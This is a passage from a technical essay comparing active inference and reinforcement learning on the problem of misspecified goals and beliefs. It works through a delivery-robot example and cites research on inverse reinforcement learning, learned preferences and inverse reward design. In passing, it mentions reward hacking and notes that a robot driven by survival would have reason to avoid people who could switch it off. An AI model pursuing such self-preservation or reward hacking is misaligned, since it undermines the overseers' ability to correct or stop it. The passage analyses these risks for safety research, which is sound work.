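| Both right | 30 | 10% | 4.0 / 3.3 | slow | 3.3 |

Curiosity doesn't correct the mistake. At λ = 1, subtracting the information gain changes the mistaken robot's scores to about 1.50 and 3.24. Small errors are harmless, though, because the robot goes slowly whenever it estimates the chance of a bump at more than about 7.7%.

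Critics say that active inference moves the specification problem into the generative model. The example suggests that they are right, and that a wrong prediction in the same model can do as much harm as a misspecified preference.

### What the robot's choices reveal

Someone who sees the robot take the fast route can't tell which mistake caused this choice. The slow route takes 2 minutes longer, so the robot chooses it only if the weight on a bump, multiplied by the extra chance of a bump it expects on the fast route, is more than 2. With a weight of 10 and accurate predictions, the product is 10 × 0.09 = 0.9. With a weight of 30 and the false prediction, it is 30 × 0.01 = 0.3. The robot takes the fast route in both cases, so an observer can infer only that the product is below 2.

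Counting how often the robot takes each route gives more information, but not enough. Suppose it ignores information gain and picks each route with probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$. With a weight of 10 and accurate predictions, it takes the fast route on 75% of trips. A robot with a weight of 30 that puts the chance of a bump at 4% does the same, because it expects costs of 2.2 and 3.3, which are also 1.1 apart.

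If both robots predicted bumps accurately in another building, we could tell them apart by moving them there. But the robot with the weight of 30 might underestimate every chance of a bump by a factor of three. Where the true chance is $p$, it would minimize minutes plus $30 \times p/3$, which is minutes plus $10p$. It would then behave in every building like an accurate robot with a weight of 10.

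Economists face the same difficulty when they try to infer people's preferences from their decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey that work alongside inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. They compare how many quantities behaviour reveals with how many an observer wants to know. For a world with 10 states and 3 actions, their formulas give 20 numbers describing the behaviour and 321 describing the agent's discount factor, rewards and beliefs.

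A reward function equal to the logarithm of the probability of each of the agent's actions always fits its behavior perfectly, whatever the agent believes about the future. But this function attaches value to actions instead of outcomes, so it can fail as soon as the world changes. For example, an observer might say that a cautious delivery robot takes the slow corridor because it likes that corridor. If the fast corridor became as quiet as the slow one, the observer would predict no change, but a robot that cared about time and bumps would switch.

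Researchers can get around the problem by assuming that the agent's beliefs match reality, though even then they need some restriction on the rewards. They can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win the game and inferred their beliefs about where to aim.

A third option is to watch the agent in different conditions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that an agent's optimal behaviour under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, or two discount rates, determines its rewards up to a constant. The proof applies only to behaviour that is optimal for the real transition probabilities, so it doesn't cover a robot that underestimates bumps everywhere.

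A wrong assumption about how an agent decides can lead to wrong conclusions about what it wants. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far an agent can depart from each standard model of behaviour before this happens. A designer who assumed that the delivery robot had accurate beliefs would conclude from its fast trips that its weight was at most 22.2. The designer would then raise the weight, but would have to go above 200 before the robot changed its route.

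No observation of choices can undo the exchange between beliefs and values that Rosas and colleagues describe. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and value $u_i$, the exchange replaces them with

$$p_i' \;\propto\; (\alpha+\beta u_i)\,p_i, \qquad u_i' \;=\; \frac{u_i}{\alpha+\beta u_i}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that keep $\alpha+\beta u_i$ positive. A plan with expected value $x$ then has expected value $x/(\alpha+\beta x)$. For positive $\alpha$, this rises whenever $x$ does, so the ranking of plans stays the same in any environment.

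### The complete class theorem

Some proponents use the complete class theorem, a result from statistical decision theory, to justify turning costs into beliefs. A decision rule specifies what an agent does after each possible observation, and it is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. In the version of the theorem that Friston and colleagues use, every admissible rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* gives a stronger version, in which, for any admissible rule and any given cost function, some generative model with prior beliefs makes the rule optimal.

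Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know whether the fast corridor is quiet, with bumps on 1% of trips, or busy, with bumps on 10%. At a weight of 30, the fast route has an expected loss of 1.3 if the corridor is quiet and 4.0 if it is busy, while the slow route has an expected loss of 3.3 either way. Always going fast is admissible because no other rule does as well when the corridor is quiet. It is also optimal for any robot that puts the probability of a quiet corridor above about 26%. The theorem therefore guarantees that some beliefs justify the fast route, even in a building where the corridor is busy every day.

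The theorem still rules out some choices when the cost function is fixed. A third route that took 4 minutes and had a 10% chance of a bump would have a cost of 7.0, and no belief about the fast corridor could make that route the best choice. If an observer may also choose the cost function, this restriction disappears, because a cost function that rates all outcomes equally makes every route optimal.

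The theorem guarantees that a Bayesian description of the behaviour exists, but not that its beliefs are accurate or that its costs are the ones a designer wanted. Many pairs of beliefs and costs can fit the same behaviour. Friston and colleagues say that replacing cost functions with prior beliefs about transitions resolves this ambiguity "in one sense". The designer then specifies everything as prior beliefs, but can still specify the wrong ones.

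The theorem's generality gives engineers a reason to doubt the larger claim about misspecification. An agent that hacks its reward by an admissible rule also has a Bayesian description, so having one doesn't prevent hacking.

### Goals inside the transition beliefs

In most of the designs discussed so far, the agent predicts what each plan will lead to and uses a separate distribution to rate the outcomes. Friston and colleagues also describe a design from 2012 without this division, in which the agent's beliefs about how one hidden state follows another don't depend on its actions.

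An engineer first solves the ordinary control problem by finding the best action in every state, then sets the agent's transition beliefs to the movements those actions would produce. When the agent runs, it infers its current state, uses these beliefs to predict the next state and observation, and takes the action most likely to produce that observation. It needs to know only how its actions change what it senses, for instance that turning left brings the left-hand corridor into view. Friston and colleagues show that such an agent acts exactly as the optimal policy would.

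The delivery robot would believe that it moves from the fork into the slow corridor, and it would steer to make this true. The robot has no cost function, but the engineer needed one to write its beliefs. If the engineer had used a weight of 10, the robot would believe that it moves into the fast corridor. It would believe the same thing if the engineer had used the correct weight and the false figure of 2%. Someone who read the robot's model could not tell whether the goal or the prediction was wrong, because the engineer combined the two when writing the belief.

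Friston and colleagues argue that prior beliefs can also specify movements that a value function over states can't. An agent that always moves towards higher value can't circle back to where it started, but walking and handwriting involve this kind of circular movement. This gives designers a useful way to express goals that value functions of that kind can't, but it also lets them express more wrong goals.

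In their mountain car model, the agent instead represents its own future actions as hidden states. These imagined actions needn't match what it can really do. Its transition beliefs run backwards, from each state to the one it probably came from, so the agent assumes that it will reach its goal and infers what it must have done to get there.

### How a model becomes too optimistic

Assuming success can hide the risks. Suppose the delivery robot assumes that it will deliver the parcel within 3 minutes without bumping anyone, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which route it took. The fast route succeeds 90% of the time and the slow route 99%. If both routes were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it took the slow one is 0.99/(0.90 + 0.99), or 52%.

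That is close to even odds, although the designer considers a bump as bad as half an hour's delay. The odds would be the same if the designer considered it as bad as a year's delay, because the robot has assumed that no bump will happen. If success means arriving within 1 minute, only the fast route qualifies, so the robot infers with certainty that it took that route, and it again expects no bumps.

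Control as inference, a related approach that adds an imaginary variable for whether each step was optimal, can fail in the same way. Millidge and colleagues explain that the standard remedy is to require the agent's beliefs about future states to follow its model of the dynamics, so that it can influence events only through its actions. Without this requirement, the agent plans as though it could change the dynamics at will to avoid bad outcomes, and so it takes too many risks. The earlier robot lacked such a requirement. It minimised free energy over its own predictions, and so predicted a fast trip with no bumps.

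According to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), active inference keeps a distribution over observations that is biased towards the preferred ones, and does not keep a separate, accurate one. Millidge and colleagues note that some philosophers of mind would welcome this because they regard perception and action as one continuous process.

That description doesn't fit every version of active inference. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent by a prediction model of what follows from each course of action and a preference model of what the agent would like to happen. The two must agree on anything they share, such as how hidden states produce observations. Wei also keeps the preference distribution separate from the transition probabilities. A designer who builds the delivery robot this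 way can correct the 2% without changing the weight of 30.

Separating the two models doesn't make the predictions accurate. In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013) have the agent compare the states it desires with those it can attain, yet they still list optimism bias as a natural consequence of their formulation. They count this in the theory's favour because people are optimistic too.

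Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy (2025), in *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, model the bias as a very precise link between states and observations that is tilted towards good outcomes. In their simulations, an agent may lose its optimism during development if it experiences enough negative events. They regard optimism as adaptive in people, noting that optimists tend to have a better quality of life, and hope to use the model in research on depression.

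A similar bias could explain the delivery robot's false belief. Suppose it makes 100 trips by the fast route and its contact sensor records 10 bumps, but it dismisses eight of them as false alarms. It then estimates the chance of a bump at 2%, and a thousand more trips wouldn't correct that estimate.

### Learning a model while pursuing a goal

A false belief can also last because the agent never does anything that would test it. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, simulated a simplified bacterium searching for the source of a chemical. At each step it senses whether the concentration rises or falls in the direction it faces. It can run forward or tumble to face a random direction. It prefers a rising concentration, and it has to learn what running and tumbling do.

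They compared agents that learned while pursuing only the goal, only information, or both with agents that learned by acting at random. After 4,000 steps of learning, each agent had 1,000 steps to get more than 50 units closer to the source. Of the agents that had pursued only the goal, 36% failed, and extending the learning to 10,000 steps made no difference. All the agents in the other three groups succeeded.

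In one failed model, the agent believed that tumbling was more likely than running to lead to a rising concentration, even when it was already facing the right way. It therefore kept tumbling and never found out what running would do. An agent that also valued information, given a similarly faulty model, tumbled for about 900 steps. By then it had so little left to learn from tumbling that it tried running, and it kept running because that worked.

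Agents that pursued both the goal and information needed the least learning to get close to the source, yet their models were less accurate overall than those of agents that acted at random. They had learned mostly about running up the gradient and much less about the rest. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that a model can support good behaviour because it departs from the truth. Their result is a good argument for leaving irrelevant things unlearned, but it doesn't justify the delivery robot's figure of 2%, because the robot's choice of route depends on that number.

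The robot's mistake is easier to correct than the bacterium's, because the robot believes the fast route is safe and so uses it, which gives it evidence about the route. Suppose its 2% estimate carries as much weight as 50 trips, and it averages in each new trip. It will then take about 120 more trips, with 12 bumps, before its estimate passes 7.7% and it switches to the slow route. If the estimate comes from 1,000 trips made while the office was half empty, the switch will take about 2,400 more trips, with about 240 bumps. These figures assume that the robot counts every bump and keeps its sensor on.

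### How much a wrong model can cost

Wei proves a bound that separates the damage from a wrong goal and from a wrong model. It compares an agent that plans with the wrong rewards and transition probabilities to an ideal agent that has the right ones. The mistaken agent's loss of total discounted reward satisfies

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \frac{(C+1)\,\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\,\epsilon_P}$$

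Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\epsilon_R$ is the average error in the reward at each step. $\epsilon_P$ is the average error in the model, measured as the KL divergence from the true next-state probabilities to the predicted ones. $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward in the agent's own reward function. The remaining error, $\epsilon_\pi$, is how much worse the mistaken agent calculates the ideal agent's actions to be than its own. $C$ is an upper bound on how many times more often the mistaken agent gets into any situation than the ideal agent does.

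With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound multiplies the reward error by 10 and the model-error term by 90 times the largest reward, then multiplies both by $C+1$. If the largest reward is 1, then before the multiplication by $C+1$, an average reward error of 0.1 contributes 1, and a model error of 0.005 nats, which makes the square root in the bound 0.1, contributes 9. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multipliers rise from 10 and 90 to 100 and 9,900.

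Model errors matter more than reward errors because they accumulate. A wrong reward affects the score only at its own step, but a wrong prediction of the next state also distorts the estimated value of every step after it. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 looks about ten steps ahead and can make such an error at each one, so the total error can grow with the square of the horizon.

Wei warns that the bound describes a worst case and may be far too pessimistic, since errors in the reward and the model can cancel. The bound is also uninformative even for small model errors. $C$ is never less than 1, so the model error of 0.005 nats gives a limit of at least 18, but an agent can't lose more than 10 in total if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

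The bound doesn't help with the delivery robot, because the ideal robot never takes the fast route and the mistaken one always does, so there is no finite $C$. Even if the ideal robot took the fast route once in a hundred trips, $C$ would be 100. The bound is therefore weakest when an agent is falsely optimistic about things a well-informed agent would avoid. It gives a reason to worry about predictions as well as preferences in long tasks, but it can't show that wrong predictions do more harm in practice.

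### Whether all differences lie in the model

Da Costa and colleagues consider it an advantage that "all differences in behaviour are explicit in differences in world model". By "world model" they mean the whole generative model, including preferences, and they expect users to write an agent's goals and commitments into it.

The statement is true for two agents that share everything else, and it is useful for finding faults. The agents must share even the free-energy formula and the planner. The delivery robot changed its route under different formulas while its preferences and predictions stayed the same, and a different planner could also change its route. The reverse of the statement is false, because the robot with the wrong weight and the robot with the wrong prediction have different models but make the same trips.

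Their paper also claims that active inference is universal, since any reinforcement-learning agent that meets the paper's assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some "implicit" models. A user who can't read these models learns little from them. The main assumption is that an agent responds deterministically to its environment when the environment is described in enough detail, as a large object does in classical physics. Wei says it remains open whether real environments satisfy this assumption.

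Da Costa and colleagues add that minimising expected free energy makes agents averse to risk, which matters in applications such as robot-assisted surgery. But an agent can avoid only the dangers it predicts. The delivery robot with the false 2% estimate is strongly averse to bumps but predicts little risk of them on the fast route.

### The same exposure in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is no safer, at least when the agent plans with a model. A model-based reinforcement-learning robot with a weight of 30 and the same 2% would calculate the same costs of 1.6 and 3.3 and take the same route. Tschantz and colleagues say that the loop in which an agent's model guides the actions that supply its data is one of the main obstacles in that field too.

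Both kinds of planner also tend to choose the plans whose value their models most overestimate. Suppose a robot has tried five routes 20 times each, and every route takes 1 minute and has a 10% chance of a bump. There is a 48% chance that at least one route has had no bumps so far. A robot that estimates bump risk from its records alone will expect that route to have a cost of 1.0, but with a weight of 30 on bumps, the true expected cost is 4.0.

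Active inference has some advantage here because the version that Tschantz and colleagues tested rewards the agent for learning about its own model. Reinforcement-learning engineers have to add a method of exploration, but it can be simple. In the bacterium experiment, acting at random during learning also prevented every failure. Tschantz and colleagues expect random exploration to do worse in more complex environments, and it did do worse in a larger one they tried.

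Model-free reinforcement learning doesn't need to predict bumps. The robot keeps a running average of each route's cost, which after enough trips would approach 4.0 for the fast route and 3.3 for the slow one. But it has to bump into people to learn this. Rawat and Rust note that engineers increasingly train such agents in simulation for this reason, and that most successful recent applications rely on a model to simulate the outcomes. If the chance of a bump in the simulator is 2%, the robot will learn to take the fast route there and will take it in the real corridor too.

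## Getting preferences from survival, experience or people

So far, a designer has written the delivery robot's preferences, either directly or by converting a cost function. Animals have preferences that nobody wrote, and proponents of active inference often have animals in mind when they say their agents need no reward function. If a robot could get its preferences from the conditions of its survival, from experience or from watching people, no designer would have to choose a weight on bumps and risk getting it wrong.

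### Preferences as conditions of survival

A healthy person's body temperature stays close to 37 °C for a lifetime. Organisms in general keep returning to a limited set of states, as *How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences* explains, and they die when they stop. A record of an animal's states over its life would show that healthy states were common and dangerous ones rare. In a probability distribution based on that record, dangerous states have low probability, so they are surprising in the technical sense. An animal that acts to keep its surprise low will drink before it is badly dehydrated and find shade before it overheats. According to the survival argument, this probability distribution is the animal's prior preferences.

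De Vries recounts a version from physics. It assumes that the animal and its surroundings have a steady distribution $p$, so that the probability of finding them in any given state doesn't change over time. Let $\alpha$ stand for the animal's internal states and actions, and $y$ for what it senses. Apart from a component that circulates without changing the probabilities, $\alpha$ then changes at a rate

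$$\dot\alpha \;\propto\; -\nabla_\alpha\big[-\ln p(\alpha,y)\big]$$

The term in brackets is surprise, and the minus sign in front means that the animal's states tend to move in the direction that lowers surprise fastest. An animal that drifts into an unusual state tends to return to a usual one.

In this formula, $p$ describes what the system does, whereas in a designed agent $\tilde p$ describes what somebody wants. The two roughly coincide for animals, because those whose usual states were bad for them died out. The mathematics doesn't guarantee the same for a machine. A robot that bumped into people every day for years could also have a steady distribution, with bumps among its usual states.

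### The dark room

A dark, silent room is very predictable, so an animal that only wanted to avoid surprise could apparently walk into one and stay there. In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

Thornton, the information theorist, presents a dilemma. Surprise depends on the probabilities an agent assigns to what it senses. If the agent takes these from how often it receives each raw signal, it should go to the nearest dark room. If it can interpret its signals in any way, any behaviour will reduce surprise under some interpretation, so the principle is true by definition.

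Friston replies that the objection confuses the variability of the signals, which is zero in a dark room, with their average surprise under the animal's model, which can be high there. Suppose an animal's model gives light a probability of 0.95 and darkness 0.05. Its average surprise is 0.20 nats per moment if it lives as its model predicts, and 3.00 nats in constant darkness. For a cave animal with the probabilities reversed, average surprise in constant darkness is only 0.05 nats. Cave-adapted animals do exist, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point about bats.

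Sun and Firestone (2020) point out in *The Dark Room Problem* that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, so hunger alone doesn't give the animal a reason to leave. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who could lie there and correctly forecast that "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". For hunger to drive the animal out, its priors have to keep hunger improbable even when all the evidence predicts it, and such a prior works as a desire to eat.

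Friston's reply answers the narrow objection, because an agent with suitable priors will leave the room. But he concedes that the instruction to reduce surprise doesn't determine what an agent pursues. A bat and a person can both follow it and end up in different places because natural selection and learning have given them different priors.

Sun and Firestone worry that this makes the theory empty. They compare it with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky asked why people talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or equally true of any behaviour. Similarly, one could explain dancing by saying that people predict they won't stand still.

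Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) replied in *Curious Inferences* that an agent which minimises prediction error over the long term will explore, and so leave the room. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in their reply *Controlled Optimism*, appealed to optimistic predictions. They wrote that some strong predictions are innate, such as those for bodily needs, while others grow stronger as an animal repeats an action, or come from parents and peers.

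In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a comfortable temperature and a drip that supplies everything the body needs. Most people would still want to leave. Curiosity explains some of this, but people also replay favourite songs, which teach them almost nothing. Optimism doesn't explain it either, they argue, because a prediction counts as optimistic only if it matches what somebody wants. For example, an optimistic ascetic expects a day of solitary meditation, while an optimistic host expects a feast. Calling these predictions optimistic therefore relies on the desires that the theory was supposed to replace.

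This may not be a problem for biologists, who can study where an animal's desires came from, but it matters more to engineers because a new robot has no ancestors to inherit priors from. Curiosity might lead the robot to leave a dark room, but it wouldn't give it the goal of delivering a parcel.

### A machine with a job

Thornton imagines four "cambots", camera robots that are supposed to film a football match. All four minimise surprise, but each assigns probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture, they all reduce their surprise without filming the match. The first robot treats pink as slightly unlikely for a solid object and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second expects pictures to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. The third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth has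 knowledge of football, identifies the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

Friston answers that evolution or a designer would select the possible cambot with the lowest average free energy. The philosopher Clark objects that somebody must first specify a job to judge the robots by and a period to average over. Friston replies that the theory does specify the job, which is "to minimize free-energy over time, nothing more, and nothing less".

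That answer is reasonable for an organism, whose persistence needs no further purpose. But a cambot's job is to film football, and it could persist for years in the back room with the flag without filming any. Friston also says that specifying an environment is enough to specify its best inhabitant. Clark doubts this, because many kinds of animal live in the same wood. Likewise, a mouse may persist in an office building as successfully as a delivery robot.

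The delivery robot needs a charged battery and working wheels to keep running. A slow collision with a person may hurt the person and leave the robot undamaged, so survival gives the robot little reason to avoid such collisions. It would have more reason to avoid people who might switch it off, and few designers would want that.

The owner could copy natural selection by scrapping bad robots and building more like the good ones, but would need a rule for telling them apart. If the rule is to keep the robots with the lowest average of minutes plus 10 per bump, those that take the fast route survive, because they average 2.0 and the others 3.1. The selection rule would then contain the designer's original mistake. Selection can find priors that nobody would have thought of, but they will be good only by the owner's standard.

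### Counting what happens

An animal that is still alive has some evidence that its experiences so far are compatible with living. It might therefore learn to prefer what it has usually experienced. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, built agents that do this. The agent keeps a count for every kind of outcome, starting at 1, and adds to it whenever that outcome occurs. If outcome $i$ has occurred $n_i$ times, its average preferred probability is

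$$\tilde p(o_i) \;=\; \frac{1+\eta\, n_i}{\sum_j (1+\eta\, n_j)}$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. (When planning, the agent draws a random set of preferences consistent with its counts, so its preferences vary more while the counts are small.)

Suppose the delivery robot makes 50 trips by the fast route, with 5 bumps, and 10 by the slow route, with none. With $\eta = 1$, its counts are:

| Outcome | Count | Preferred probability |
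|---|---|---|
| 1 minute, no bump | 46 | 0.719 |
| 1 minute, bump | 6 | 0.094 |
| 3 minutes, no bump | 11 | 0.172 |
| 3 minutes, bump | 1 | 0.016 |

On the fast route, the robot's aversion to a bump is $\ln(46/6)$, or 2.04 nats, but the designer wanted 30. The counts also make a clean slow trip 1.43 nats worse than a clean fast one, so a bump is about as bad as 2.8 minutes of delay. The robot takes the fast route because its pragmatic value is 1.25 nats higher than the slow route's.

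More experience doesn't help, because as fast trips accumulate, the ratio of clean trips to bumps approaches 9 to 1 and the aversion approaches $\ln 9$, or 2.20 nats. To learn an aversion of 30 nats, the robot would have to bump someone only once in about ten trillion trips. If it bumped someone on most trips, it would learn to prefer bumps. Counting makes common outcomes seem acceptable, but designers often worry most about accidents that are already common.

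The robot's choices also feed back into its preferences. After 50 more fast trips with 5 more bumps, the count for a fast trip with a bump reaches 11, the same as for a slow trip without one. From then on, further fast trips make the robot prefer bumping someone to arriving safely two minutes later. The next table shows how much the robot's preferences depend on which trips it made first.

| Trips so far | Aversion to a bump on the fast route (nats) | Route the robot prefers |
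|---|---|---|
| 50 fast with 5 bumps, 10 slow with none | 2.04 | fast |
| 10 fast with 1 bump, 50 slow with none | 1.61 | slow |
| 1,050 fast with 105 bumps, 10 slow with none | 2.19 | fast |

The robot in the second row takes the route the designer wanted, but only out of habit. Its preferences penalize bumps on the fast route even less than the other robots' preferences do.

Sajid and colleagues found similar results. They first trained a world model and froze it, so that only the preferences could change. One test used FrozenLake, a simulated grid of ice with holes and a goal, but without the usual reward for reaching the goal or penalty for falling into a hole. When the map stayed the same, agents that learned preferences over hidden states settled in a small part of the lake and became more and more confident in their preference for it. The agents explored most when the map changed every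 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they went straight to one of two preferred places, whatever the map.

Another test used a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles. The agents received a value of 1 on red tiles and 2 on green ones, but only as another observation, with nothing to mark 2 as better. They developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls, and agents that started beside a wall often stayed there. The priors they learned kept them in front of a blank wall, although an agent with suitable priors may leave a dark room.

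Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that learned preferences can conflict with objective goals, and give kleptomania as a human example. They also acknowledge that removing the reward removes the designer's only clear way to communicate a task, so they consider the method unsuitable for autonomous vehicles unless somebody establishes precise preferences under supervision. Torresan and colleagues had claimed that active inference agents can't in general learn what they should do. These agents can learn preferences, but they learn to prefer what usually happens to them.

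The designer still chooses which outcomes get separate counts. A robot that counted only "arrived" and "didn't arrive" would learn no aversion to bumps. The designer also chooses the learning rate, where the robot practises and when it stops learning.

The designer can add the missing aversion through the starting counts, but most of it disappears the first time the robot bumps someone. Suppose the count starts at 1 for a clean fast trip and at one ten-trillionth for a fast trip with a bump. After nine clean trips, the aversion is about 32 nats. If the robot bumps someone on the tenth trip, the aversion falls to 2.3 nats, because the bump adds 1 to its count. To prevent this, the designer has to stop the robot learning about bumps or start with counts in the trillions, and either way has written the preference by hand.

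### Learning from demonstrations

The robot's own experience includes all its mistakes. A skilled person's trips should contain fewer, so they may be a better source of preferences. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) treat setting prior preferences as the same question as designing rewards, and propose to answer it with demonstrations.

Their method trains a neural network on pairs of consecutive observations from an expert. Given the present observation, the network predicts what the expert would see next, and the agent treats that prediction as its preference. The preference can therefore change along the way, so it can include the mountain car's detour away from the goal, which a single preference for the goal position leaves out. These staged preferences come from the expert's demonstrations, whereas Torresan and colleagues had to write theirs by hand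 for their 3×3 grid.

At every step the agent computes

$$R_t \;=\; \ln\tilde p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t)\;-\;\ln\frac{p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{q(s_{t+1}\mid o_{t+1})}$$

These are the pragmatic and epistemic terms of expected free energy for a single step, after action $a_t$. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then uses $R_t$ as its reward.

Shin and colleagues tested this on three standard control tasks: the mountain car, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging up a jointed arm. They used 5,000 pairs of observations to learn the preferences and averaged the results over 50 runs. They report that learned preferences worked better than a fixed preference for the goal, with which the agent hardly learned at all on the mountain car. The epistemic term made no significant difference. These comparisons are hard to check because the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which experimental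 setting is which.

They also compared the method with two established ways of learning from experts. It did better than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on both tasks where the latter worked at all. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action in each situation, did about as well as the new method on the mountain car and the jointed arm, and better on the pole. So the new method is competitive on small problems but has no clear advantage over direct copying.

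Shin and colleagues used artificial experts, taken from a public collection of agents that had learned these tasks by reinforcement learning. The preferences learned from these experts therefore came indirectly from a reward function that somebody wrote.

Learning from human experts has a different problem, because they don't show the robot what to avoid in situations they never enter. Suppose a careful courier makes 100 trips, all by the slow route, and bumps someone once. If the robot counts these outcomes as before, its preferences favour the slow route by about 4.6 nats, as the designer wants. But both outcomes on the fast route still have their starting count of 1, so the robot has no aversion to a bump there. If somebody closed the slow corridor, the robot would have no reason to take care in the fast one.

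The courier took the slow route to avoid hurting people, but the robot has learned only to take the slow route. Inverse reinforcement learning is ill-posed because many different rewards explain the same behaviour, and Shin and colleagues say that their approach removes this problem. It does give a single answer, by treating the expert's usual observations as the goal. But the courier's observations depend on the building and on the courier's beliefs as well as on what the courier wanted.

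In *R-AIF*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2024) use demonstrations to teach preferences to simulated robots that work from camera images and rarely receive a reward signal. A picture of the finished task gives such a robot little guidance on the steps leading up to it, and writing preferences over realistic camera images by hand is impractical. They therefore train a network on a few demonstrations to propose preferred states at each moment. The robot then adds its own attempts to the demonstrations, with a signal marking each attempt as a success or failure, and revises its preferences as it practises.

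Nguyen and colleagues report that their agent learned faster and more stably than DreamerV3, a strong reinforcement-learning agent with a learned world model, and than two earlier active inference agents. They also report higher total rewards and success rates. These results are good evidence that learned preferences can guide a robot when rewards are rare, but weaker evidence about misspecification, because the researchers took the definition of success as given.

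That definition is a reward function with two values, and it can leave things out. If success for the delivery robot means that the parcel arrives, every trip with a bump counts as a success. Suppose the designer adds "without bumping anyone", and the robot counts only its successful trips. After 100 practice trips on each route, with 90 successes on the fast one and 99 on the slow one, it prefers the slow route by 0.5 nats. After 200 fast trips and 100 slow ones, it prefers the fast route, because it has collected more successes there. (R-AIF uses neural networks and a more elaborate way of learning from successes, so it needn't make this particular mistake.)

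Whoever collects demonstrations chooses whose behaviour to record and under what conditions. A courier paid per delivery may hurry down the fast corridor, and a robot that learns from that courier will probably do the same.

### Staying uncertain about the goal

After learning from a courier, the robot treats its preferences as settled. It could instead treat the designer's instructions as evidence about a goal it doesn't yet know. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this idea within reinforcement learning as assistance games in 2016 and inverse reward design in 2017.

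Inverse reward design starts from the fact that a designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind. Suppose the delivery robot's designer tested it in a crowded building, where the fast route had a 40% chance of a bump and the slow route 1%. There, any weight above about 5.1 makes the robot take the slow route. The designer tried $w = 10$, saw the right behaviour and stopped adjusting the weight. In the office, where the fast route has a 10% chance of a bump, the same weight makes the robot wrongly take the fast route.

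A robot using inverse reward design asks which true weights $w$ would explain why the designer wrote $\hat w = 10$:

$$P(w\mid \hat w) \;\propto\; P(\hat w\mid w,\ \text{test building})\;P(w)$$

Writing 10 worked equally well in the test building whether the designer's true weight was 10 or 30. If the robot considered these two weights equally likely beforehand, it still does. Its expected costs in the office are:

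| True weight | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Average of the two | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Uncertainty alone doesn't correct the mistake, because a robot that minimises the average still takes the fast route. The robot also has to be cautious. If it minimises the worst case, it goes slowly, because that lowers the worst case from 4.0 to 3.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined uncertainty about the reward with risk-averse planning for this reason. Somebody has to decide how cautious the robot should be, because a very cautious one may refuse to do anything useful.

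In an assistance game, the robot tries to serve a person's goal without knowing at the start what that goal is. While it works, it can learn more about the goal from what the person says and does. If it could find out the true weight before each choice, it would go fast when the weight is 10 and slowly when it is 30, which would lower its average loss from 3.0 to 2.65 minutes. A truthful answer about the weight is worth 0.35 minutes, or 21 seconds, on a single trip. Over 100 trips the same answer would save 35 minutes, so the robot has a good reason to ask once and remember.

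De Vries is right that a standard reinforcement-learning agent can't resolve doubts about its reward, but these methods address that problem while keeping rewards. An ordinary active inference agent with fixed preferences can't resolve doubts about its preferences either. Sajid and colleagues' agents are uncertain about their preferences, but they learn from their own experience, which isn't evidence of what anybody wants.

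A designer using active inference can do the same by making the weight a hidden state, much as Dutta and colleagues did with a user's intentions. The robot then has a separate set of preferences for each possible weight and averages them according to its beliefs about which weight is right. It also values the information in the answer for its own sake, so it may ask more often than it needs to.

To learn from people, the robot also needs a model of how their behaviour depends on what they want. Suppose its model predicts that people complain after 90% of bumps if the true weight is 30, and after 30% if it is 10. The people in this office mind bumps very much, but they are polite and complain after only 2 of 10. The robot calculates that a weight of 10 is more than 600,000 times as likely as 30. This leaves it almost no uncertainty to resolve by asking, so it doesn't ask and keeps taking the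 fast route.

The designer must also list the goals that the robot considers possible. If the list contains only weights of 10 and 15, the robot will take the fast route whatever anyone tells it, because both are below 22.2. If every goal on the list ignores the force of a bump, the robot can't learn to take force into account, even if it learns the right weight.

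## Checking whether the goals were specified correctly

Suppose an inspector has to judge the delivery robot before it starts work. Its designer wrote preferences over sensor readings, with a weight of 10 on a bump and λ = 1. The inspector can examine the robot's model and ask the designer what the robot ought to do, but doesn't know that the right weight is 30.

### Reading preferences as exchange rates

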